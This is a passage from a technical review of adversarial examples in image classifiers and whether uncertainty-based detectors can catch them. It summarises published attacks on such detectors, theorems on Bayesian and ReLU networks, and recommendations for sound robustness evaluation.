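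Random noise also moves an image off the manifold almost at right angles. Each letter image has 784 pixels, but only six numbers control how the generator transforms a given letter in a given font, so the image can move along the manifold in only six independent directions. On average, less than 1% of a random perturbation's squared length lies along those directions. A detector therefore can't tell an attack from camera noise just by checking whether an image is slightly off the manifold.

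### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. For each class, they trained an encoder that turns an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. They then changed each number in the code by at most 0.3, searching for a decoded image that the classifier misclassified.

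Such examples existed but were much harder to find than ordinary ones. Some changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. The decoders only approximate the true manifold, and most of the results on photographs of faces were not very realistic.

The researchers varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As the classifier's test error fell, attacks restricted to the manifold succeeded less often, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They conclude that adversarial examples on the manifold are essentially ordinary classification errors that an attacker searched for. A detector cannot find these examples by measuring distance from the manifold, because they look like natural data.

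Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found the same kind of error in a very accurate classifier. The classifier had to determine which of two concentric spheres a point was on, in 500 dimensions and with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points.

They then ran PGD but moved the point back onto its sphere after every step, so it stayed on the manifold and kept its true label. The attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error the attack found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

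Errors can be this rare and this close because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance d to the nearest error is at most about

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. Making the classifier 100,000 times as accurate only slightly more than doubles the distance.

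The bound holds for any classifier of these spheres, but it may have little bearing on photographs. The sphere's surface has 499 dimensions, whereas natural images supposedly occupy a region with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. When Gilmer and colleagues used fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors. They also trained a simpler network, better suited to spheres, which learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited data, so errors on the manifold are not inevitable.

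### Fragile features that predict the class

Even if an adversarial example lies off the manifold as a whole, the patterns that fool the network may be familiar to it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

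$$E[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

A useful feature is robust if its correlation with the label stays positive after an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It helps classify natural images, but a small perturbation can reverse the correlation.

To test whether such features matter, the researchers built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For each image, they chose a target class and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class. They relabelled the image to match, so a picture of a dog might have the label "cat". A new network trained on these pictures still classified unaltered test images with good accuracy.

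The picture still shows a dog, so the new network must have learned to recognize cats largely from the perturbations. The perturbations therefore contain patterns that also occur in natural pictures of cats.

Fragile patterns that predict a class are a problem for a detector that measures epistemic uncertainty. The training data contain plenty of evidence that these patterns predict a class such as "cat", so the model's epistemic uncertainty about them should be low. Separately trained networks probably learn similar patterns, which is how Ilyas and colleagues explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The members of an ensemble may therefore predict the same wrong class.

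A dog's shape with a cat's fine texture is still unusual, and a model that used both kinds of feature might be uncertain about it. Ilyas and colleagues also concede that some adversarial examples have other causes. In an experiment they cite, another researcher produced adversarial examples, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary images.

### A theorem about ideal models

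Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, examine the next assumption, that a good model is uncertain off the data manifold. They call an input adversarial only if the model classifies it confidently and it either lies far from the training data or is a perturbed version of an input that the model confidently assigns to another class.

Their theorem concerns a Bayesian neural network with two classes and a continuous output p, the probability of class 1. A prediction is confident if p is below ε or above 1 − ε, with ε = 0.1 for example. The training data must not contain the same input with both labels. The theorem has two conditions:

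- **The model has the same symmetries as the data.** If rotating an input never changes its true class, rotating it must not change the prediction either. The model must also classify every training example, and every transformed version of it, correctly and with complete certainty.
- **Uncertainty rises quickly enough.** Around each of these examples there is a ball within which the prediction stays confident. Outside all the balls, the mutual information between the prediction and the weights must exceed H(ε), the entropy of a prediction with probability ε. For ε = 0.1, that is 0.325 nats.

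The balls exist because the output is continuous. At a training example of class 1, p is exactly 1, so it must stay above 1 − ε for at least a short distance. The proof then considers any input x:

1. If x lies inside a ball, the model confidently gives it the same class as the example at the centre, which is correct.
2. If x lies outside all the balls, its mutual information exceeds H(ε).
3. Predictive entropy is never lower than mutual information, so it exceeds H(ε) too.
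4. With two classes, this means that p lies between ε and 1 − ε, so the prediction is not confident.

The model is therefore either correct or unsure, and no input is adversarial.

The result depends mostly on the second condition, which assumes the uncertainty that a detector needs. Gal and Smith stress that they do not prove any such model exists. Read strictly, the condition fails at the edge of a ball, because continuity keeps predictive entropy there at or below H(ε) and mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. The proof still works if the condition only requires predictive entropy of at least H(ε) outside the balls.

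The symmetry condition rules out a trivial solution, in which a model is confident only about its exact training examples. Such a model has no adversarial examples, but it rejects almost every clean input. On the two spheres, a model that is unaffected by rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify both correctly. For photographs, nobody has a complete list of the changes that leave the class the same.

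### Near-exact uncertainty on synthetic digits

Gal and Smith then tested whether a real network can come close to these conditions. They trained an autoencoder to compress MNIST digits to two numbers and defined a probability distribution over those numbers for the digits 0, 1 and 4. They decoded 5,000 samples from this distribution into training images, so that they could calculate how probable any image was. Attacks on an ordinary network lowered that probability, even while the images still resembled the originals.

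For the Bayesian network, the researchers used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples the weights from very nearly the true posterior but takes too much computation for large networks. The network's mutual information was high for improbable images and low for probable ones. They attacked the network with MIM, the momentum version of BIM, drawing new weights for each gradient. As a control, they added random noise of the same strength.

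| Network | Strength | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy after attack | Entropy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| HMC | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The attack changed only slightly more of the HMC network's labels than noise did, and entropy was high. The stronger attack changed almost all of the ordinary network's labels and left that network more certain than noise did.

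The results are encouraging for near-exact Bayesian inference, but noise changed far more labels for the HMC network than for the ordinary one. The HMC network's entropy was also almost as high after noise as after an attack, so an entropy threshold would also flag many noisy images. The test used only three kinds of digit, all from a two-dimensional manifold.

Dropout was further from the ideal. On ordinary MNIST, its mutual information was sometimes zero where HMC's was not. Gal and Smith exploited these gaps with a gradient-free attack that searched the compressed space for points far from the training data where dropout was confident. In a small test with 15 generated images, 76% of the resulting nonsense images received a class probability above 0.9.

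Pooling several dropout networks also improved detection. On photographs of cats and dogs, the AUC of mutual information rose from 0.63 for one dropout network to 0.77 for five, and from 0.61 to 0.74 for attacks that changed the label. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which attack it used. Feng and colleagues reported implementation errors in the same researchers' other study of cats and dogs, so this result needs independent confirmation.

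### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that ReLU networks, a very common kind, are confident on some inputs where they should be uncertain. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

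The proof multiplies an input x by a growing factor α, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The line can cross only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class k is

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where v_k and a_k are constant. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of all others in proportion to α, and its softmax probability approaches 1. If its lead grows by 1 for each unit of α, for example, its probability against one rival is 0.73 at a lead of 1 and 0.99995 at a lead of 10. The proof requires that no two classes have the same v_k in any region, which is almost certain for a trained network.

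Raising the softmax temperature only delays the effect, since a larger α offsets the higher temperature. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, by contrast, the logits are weighted sums of terms that shrink as the input moves away from each training example. Every logit is therefore close to zero when the input is far from all the training examples, and the prediction is nearly uniform.

Pixel values have limits, so an image cannot be infinitely far from the training data. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range. For each of four datasets, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped images.

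They also trained networks to give uniform predictions on noise, using a method called ACET. During training, ACET searches near each noise image for the variant that the network classifies with the most confidence, and penalises that confidence. The table gives the AUC of a detector that flags low-confidence predictions. The adversarial examples come from running 80 steps of PGD on clean test images.

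| Data | Ordinary, noise | Ordinary, adversarial | ACET, noise | ACET, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.998 | 0.358 | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| SVHN | 0.943 | 0.004 | 1.000 | 0.778 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.827 | 0.034 | 1.000 | 0.512 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.672 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.267 |

ACET made noise easy to detect, but its AUC for detecting adversarial CIFAR-10 images was close to chance. Adversarial examples, unlike noise, are very close to real photographs, so a network can be uncertain far from its training data and still be confident about an adversarial example.

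### Why the two proofs are compatible

The proof about ReLU networks applies to a single network with fixed weights, while Gal and Smith's theorem applies to an average over many versions of a network. Suppose that, far from the data, half the versions give "cat" a probability of 0.9999 and the other half give "dog" 0.9999. Every version is as confident as Hein and colleagues predict, but the mean prediction is an even split. The mutual information is 0.692 nats, almost the maximum for two classes.

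If all versions favour the same class, the mean prediction is confident and the theorem's second condition fails. The theorem does not guarantee that versions of a ReLU network will disagree. Gal and Smith concede that some Bayesian networks may become uncertain too slowly or not at all, though they cite experiments in which deep ReLU versions did become uncertain far from the data. Dropout versions all come from one set of trained weights, which makes agreement more likely.

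### Clean inputs that look suspicious

Even a perfect estimate of uncertainty would not be a perfect attack detector, because unmanipulated inputs can also be uncertain. There are three main causes:

- **Ambiguity.** An ambiguous digit triggers a detector that uses predictive entropy but need not trigger one that uses mutual information, as Smith and Gal found with blended digits.
- **Noise.** A grainy photograph lies off the manifold, and the HMC experiment shows that noise can raise entropy almost as much as an attack does.
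- **Distribution shift.** New cameras, lighting or subjects can produce clean inputs unlike the training data. High epistemic uncertainty is then correct, but it is not a sign of an attack.

Hein and colleagues' results show that shift can have a serious effect. They set a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of clean CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives the share of each kind of input that falls below this threshold, calculated from their published error rates.

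| Input | Ordinary network | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 images | 5% | 5% |
| Clean CIFAR-100 images | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Clean SVHN images | 21.7% | 88.2% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 images | 0% | 41.0% |

With the ordinary network, the detector flagged more than a quarter of the CIFAR-100 images and almost none of the adversarial ones. With ACET, it flagged more adversarial images, but also most of the house numbers in SVHN. The detector cannot determine whether someone has manipulated a picture, though a defender may want to reject pictures of unfamiliar objects anyway.

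Milder shifts can also cause false alarms, as the batch tests in *USAD* showed on a newer version of CIFAR-10.

### How rare attacks affect the alarms

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives one million queries, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 95 attacks and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean queries, so fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,094 alarms are real.

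In general, if a share π of the queries is adversarial, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{adversarial}\,|\,\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Catching all 100 attacks would hardly change the result, because clean queries cause almost all the alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, roughly one clean query in 10,500. Such a threshold is hard even to set. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so on average fewer than one of them would lie above it.

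A shift that raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% adds another 9,999 false alarms and halves the share that are real.

A second check on every flagged query could help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But two uncertainty scores are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because a noisy or unfamiliar image that triggers one will often trigger the other.

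## Detection when the attacker takes the detector into account

Most of the detection rates so far come from tests in which the attacker ignored the detector. An attacker who takes it into account needs an altered input x′ that meets three conditions at once:

$$\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad C(x') \ne y, \qquad s(x') \le \tau$$

Here C(x′) is the predicted label, y is the correct label, s is the detector's score and τ is its threshold. The detector is secure only if almost no clean input has such an input nearby. A test with a fixed attack checks one input that meets the first two conditions. Even if that input has a high score, many others nearby may have a low one. The score, like the label, is computed from the input, so an attacker who knows the computation can search for inputs that lower the score.

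The third condition hinders the attacker more when changes that favour the wrong class also tend to raise the score. Suppose that, near some image, the wrong class's logit lead and the score both change linearly, and that the directions in which they rise fastest are at an angle θ of at most 90 degrees. If the attacker may not raise the score, the lead grows at most sin θ times as fast as it otherwise would. At 90 degrees the detector does not hinder the attacker, and at 30 degrees the perturbation must be twice as large. The attacker cannot favour the wrong class without raising the score only if the angle is zero. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so exact alignment is unlikely unless training enforces it. Many detectors therefore force the attacker to use a larger perturbation but do not prevent the attack.

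### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers in the 2017 study that distinguishes the three cases of attacker knowledge. Six of the ten worked much less well than their designers had believed, even against an oblivious attacker. None withstood an attacker with full knowledge. Five did not increase the perturbation size the attacker needed, three increased it slightly, and two increased it substantially, but only on simple data.

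The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbations that made the classifier choose a particular wrong class and also passed the detector.

| Detector | Data | Size without detector | Size with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Density of training data | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
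| Dropout variance | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Detector network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Dropout variance | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Feinman and colleagues proposed two scores, one based on density and one on dropout. The density score failed on CIFAR-10 even against an attacker unaware of the detector. For 80% of the images, the adversarial example had a higher density than the original, although the method depends on it being lower.

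Dropout was the most robust detector. With 30 passes per image, it detected 75% of the oblivious attacker's examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It still detected 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They attributed the attack's weakness to a loss function poorly suited to the optimiser. With a better loss function, 98% of the attacks succeeded.

The dropout detector assumes that an adversarial example's label will change depending on which units dropout turns off. The successful attack found examples that kept the same wrong label regardless. On CIFAR-10, these examples needed perturbations about five times as large as without the detector. But their L2 size was still only 1.1, which typically shifts each pixel value by 5 of 255 brightness steps, and Carlini and Wagner describe the change as imperceptible. On MNIST, the change was close to noticeable.

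Carlini and Wagner also tested a grey-box attacker, who had trained a separate network on different MNIST images and never saw the defender's parameters. 90% of the examples made on that network also fooled the defender's network. A further 15% increase in perturbation size raised this to 98%. They saw this as a partial success for dropout, because dropout makes a white-box attack almost as hard as an attack on an unknown network. They called dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

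### MagNet against an attacker with a copy

MagNet's designers claimed that it was secure against an attacker who knows everything except the parameters of its autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner (2017) call this the grey-box setting in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. The designers did not claim that MagNet would withstand an attacker with full knowledge.

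Carlini and Wagner tested this claim by training their own autoencoders and making adversarial examples that got past them. They then tried the examples on a separately trained MagNet. The sizes are averages over attacks on 1,000 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as its target.

| Data | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Mean L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 100% | 1.64 |
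| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

Keeping the autoencoders secret did not protect the system. Autoencoders trained for the same task evidently behave so similarly that an example that passes many of them also passes one the attacker has never seen. Meng's experiment with eight autoencoders had suggested that secrecy would work, but the attacker in that experiment targeted only one of the eight.

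Only the CIFAR-10 result concerns JSD, since MagNet does not use the divergence detectors on MNIST. The published code did not include the CIFAR-10 version, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it from the description in the MagNet paper. Their formula applies the temperature after the softmax, where it does not change the ranking of images. It is unclear from their paper whether their program did the same, but if it did, they tested a weaker divergence detector than Meng's.

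### Feature squeezing against stronger attacks

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested feature squeezing against an attacker with full knowledge. They first attacked each squeezer separately, looking for images that stayed misclassified after squeezing. They succeeded for every image in the tests shown here.

| Data | Squeezer | Mean L2 size without squeezer | Mean L2 size with squeezer |
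|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| MNIST | 3×3 median | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3-bit colour | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2×2 median | 0.214 | 0.205 |

Median smoothing gave no protection. Reducing the number of colours forced the attacker to make larger changes, but on CIFAR-10 these were still only about 4 brightness steps per value. He et al. then attacked the detector that compares the predictions before and after squeezing, and found it not much stronger than colour reduction alone. Similarly, fooling a combination of three unrelated detectors took hardly more distortion than fooling the strongest of them. Combining detectors with different weaknesses adds little, because an adaptive attacker can look for examples that all of them miss.

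Xu and colleagues object that these success rates do not measure robustness, because the attacker could change any pixel by any amount. They prefer to report success at a fixed limit on the perturbation. Their criticism is fair when a success rate is reported without the perturbation size, since an attacker with no limit can replace the whole image. It is weaker for the CIFAR-10 perturbations in the table, which were small.

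An attacker may not need to know about the squeezing. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) kept the original classifiers and thresholds and used attacks that ignored the detector, raising only the confidence setting κ. They used Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and EAD, a variant that also keeps the L1 size (the sum of the absolute changes) small. The table shows how often the attacks got past the joint detector when any wrong label counted as a success.

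| Data | κ | Carlini and Wagner | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 24% |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 80% |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 94% |

Xu and colleagues had tested only κ = 10. A higher κ gives the wrong label a larger logit lead, which makes it more likely to survive the squeezing. EAD had a clear advantage on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 at the higher settings. On CIFAR-10, the L2 size of the Carlini and Wagner examples also rose, from 0.27 at κ = 10 to 1.42 at κ = 50. The larger size is equivalent to about 6.5 brightness steps per value. Sharma and Chen tested 100 images per dataset, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

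### Better approximations of the posterior

Dropout only roughly approximates a Bayesian posterior, so its failure leaves open whether a better approximation would work. Some early results with Gaussian process classifiers, whose uncertainty is easier to compute than a neural network's, were encouraging. In *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017), even simple uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial examples in many tests.

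A year later, much the same group reached a different conclusion in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018). They looked for the smallest change to an input that made a Gaussian process more than 95% confident in the wrong class and no more uncertain than it had been about the original. They found one in every case, although the confidence often fell just short of the target, at about 94.8%. Keeping the uncertainty low required almost no extra perturbation. For the digits 3 and 8, the average perturbation size was 0.029 when the attack aimed only for high confidence and 0.030 when it also aimed for low uncertainty.

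Grosse and colleagues then gave the same examples to a Bayesian neural network whose parameters had not been used in the attack. It misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. When it misclassified examples made with Carlini and Wagner's attack on an ordinary network, it was generally uncertain. The researchers conclude that such measures cannot serve as a defence. Their tests cover only spam filtering and telling apart pairs of digits or items of clothing, because Gaussian processes scale poorly. The results are enough to refute a general claim of security, but they don't show how large the effect would be on photographs.

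Feng and colleagues tested neural networks directly, including one trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the most accurate method available. The attacker had full access to the model and could sample its weights. The attacker used PGD to change the predicted label, and PGD+ to change the label while also keeping predictive entropy low.

Their measure was average selective accuracy on a test set of half clean and half adversarial images. The detector rejects the most uncertain images first, and the accuracy on the remaining images is averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If every attack changes the label and the classifier makes no mistakes on clean images, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst possible one 12.5%.

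| Method | Data | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | MNIST | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Dropout | MNIST | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| HMC | FashionMNIST | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Dropout | FashionMNIST | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |

FGSM attacks were easy to detect. Under PGD, dropout usually rejected clean images before adversarial ones. HMC was clearly better than dropout and stayed above the random level on MNIST, but not on FashionMNIST. Better inference therefore improved detection but did not make it secure. The HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, and its behaviour on photographs is unknown.

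### Attacks that cause false alarms

An attacker may also want the detector to reject legitimate inputs. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) considers attacks that distort a network's uncertainty but leave its accuracy intact. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a logit lead of 5, and a perturbation reduces it to 1. The entropy rises from 0.04 to 0.58 nats, enough to trigger many detectors. The image is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because the network still classifies it correctly.

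The defender measured the false-positive rate on clean inputs, so it does not cover images altered to trigger the detector. Someone who can alter many inputs could make the service reject most of them. The operator might respond by raising the threshold, which would let more real attacks through.

Feng and colleagues attacked uncertainty in the opposite direction, making the network less uncertain about unfamiliar images. They mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with house numbers from SVHN and altered only the house numbers. With dropout, average selective accuracy fell from 77.5% to 15.3%, so the detector rejected nearly all the unaltered photographs before the house numbers. With a fixed threshold, this attack would let the house numbers through but would not cause extra false alarms, because the photographs' scores do not change.

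In *Localized Uncertainty Attacks* (Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues, 2021), uncertainty even helps the attacker, by indicating which parts of an image to alter.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Each of these tests covers particular detectors, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a result about all detectors that evaluate inputs one at a time.

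He defines two kinds of success for a clean input x with label y:

- A classifier is robust on x at distance ε if it gives the label y to every input within ε of x, including x itself.
- A classifier with a detector is robust on x at distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every other input within ε.

By the theorem, a detector that fails on a share β of clean inputs at distance ε can be converted into a classifier that never rejects an input and fails on at most a share β at distance ε/2. The classifier runs the detector on an input x̂ and returns the predicted label if the detector accepts it. Otherwise, it searches for an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂ and returns the predicted label for that input, or a random label if there is none.

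To prove the theorem, take a clean input x on which the detector is robust, and let x̂ be any altered version within ε/2 of x.

1. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.
3. The search may find some other accepted input x′ instead. This lies within ε/2 of x̂, which lies within ε/2 of x, so x′ is at most ε from x.
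4. The detector labels every accepted input within ε of x correctly, so the label of x′ is correct.

The new classifier can therefore fail only where the detector fails.

The distance is halved because the attack and the search can each move the input by that distance, and the two moves together must stay within ε of x. Suppose inputs are points on a line, x is at 0 and ε is 8, so the search covers points within 4 of the input it receives. The detector labels points up to 3 correctly, rejects those from 3 to 8 and gives the wrong label beyond 8. If an attacker moves the input to 4, the search covers 0 to 8, where every accepted point has the correct label. If the attacker moves it to 5, the search covers 1 to 9 and may return the wrong label of a point just above 8.

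Error-correcting codes have the same property, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, by rejecting any input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently. This detector also rejects some clean inputs, so its accuracy on clean inputs may fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

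### What the theorem does and does not rule out

The search can take an enormous amount of computation, because the set of inputs a neural network accepts has a complicated shape. A good detector therefore doesn't provide a practical robust classifier, and an efficient detector could in principle exist even if no efficient robust classifier does.

Tramèr replies that the construction needs no extra training data. He cites evidence suggesting that a lack of data, rather than computation, limits robust classifiers today, and he knows of no way to gain robustness from extra computation alone. This argument rests on current experience and is not part of the proof. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can reach any input within ε. It does not apply to detectors claimed to stop only oblivious attackers, or to tests on whole batches.

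Its main use is as a check on new claims. If a detector reports false-positive and false-negative rates FPR and FNR, and the classifier has an error rate R on clean inputs, the share of inputs on which the system claims to be robust is at least

$$1 - (\mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{FNR} + R)$$

For a detector with rates of 20% and 19% and a clean error of 5%, this gives 56%. By the theorem, a classifier should reach the same figure at half the distance. Tramèr compared 14 published detectors with the best robust classifiers he knew of. Four of the detectors appear in earlier sections.

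| Detector | Data and ε | Claimed robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues | MNIST, L∞, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |

Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier better than any then known, though none of the papers mentioned this breakthrough. Most had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as if they held for every attack. The comparison therefore makes claims of general robustness hard to believe, but it doesn't prove the measurements wrong.

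Results for certified defences, which have mathematical guarantees, closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the best certified detector he found was robust on 37% of images to perturbations of up to 8/255, and the best certified classifier was robust on 39% to perturbations of up to 4/255.

### How defenders reply

One reply is that a detector only needs to make attacks harder. This is useful if the attacker has to make a visible change to the image or needs more computation than is available. On CIFAR-10, dropout increased the necessary perturbation about fivefold, but Carlini and Wagner reported that the change remained invisible.

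Defenders can also keep parameters secret or choose them at random. Xu and colleagues propose choosing the squeezing parameters with cryptographic randomness, so that an attacker cannot predict the exact operation. In tests on MagNet and dropout, however, adversarial examples that worked against many versions of a defence tended to work against an unseen one too. Carlini and Wagner still considered randomness the most promising of the directions they studied, especially if someone could prevent adversarial examples from transferring between networks.

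A service could hide its scores and limit how many queries each user may send. This would hinder an attacker who learns by trial and error on the live system, but it would not have stopped the grey-box attacks on MagNet and dropout, which used the attacker's own copies and needed no practice queries.

The remaining option is to combine detection with robust training. Wiyatno and colleagues report that adding adversarial training to feature squeezing improved robustness over squeezing alone. By Tramèr's theorem, if robust classification works up to some distance, adding a detector should extend robustness to at most about twice that distance, unless the detector also implies a better classifier.

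### What a sound evaluation includes

Carlini and Wagner drew up recommendations after their study of ten detectors, and Feng and colleagues added others for Bayesian models. Together with the later tests, they suggest the following requirements:

- **Strong attacks at several confidence settings.** One detector in the 2017 study caught 99% of simple attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack it caught 81%, with a false-positive rate of 28%.
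- **An attack on the whole system.** It must target the label and the score together. A defender who claims only grey-box security should test an attacker who has trained a copy of the defence, not just one who attacks the bare classifier.
- **Both error rates.** Carlini and Wagner ask for at least the true-positive rate at 1% false positives. An accuracy of 60% could mean a useful detector with no false alarms or one that rejects most clean images.
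- **More than MNIST.** One detector worked there because border pixels are almost always black in clean digits and slightly brighter in adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10 the difference disappeared.
- **A check that the attack works.** With a large enough perturbation budget, any model should fail. If it does not, the attack probably has a fault.
- **Public code.** For seven of the ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner had to write their own version because the designers had released none.

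Checking the attack for errors can reverse a finding of robustness. Carbone and colleagues had reported that an HMC network kept 97% accuracy on MNIST under PGD. Feng and colleagues found that numerical problems had reduced many gradients to zero and that the program applied the softmax twice, which turns a probability of 0.99 in a two-class problem into 0.73. After they corrected these errors, accuracy under attack was 2.2%. They also found the double softmax in Smith and Gal's code, along with wrongly cropped noisy images and information leaking between images in a test batch.

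Recent papers meet these requirements unevenly. Of those in earlier sections, *USAD* (2026) comes closest. It reports tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a fixed false-alarm rate and adaptive attacks by its own designers. The sliding-mask detector of 2025 falls well short, because its designers chose the best threshold for each attack and did not test it against an attacker who knew about the mask. Sournac and colleagues (2026) used a strong attack, but it did not also target the uncertainty scores.
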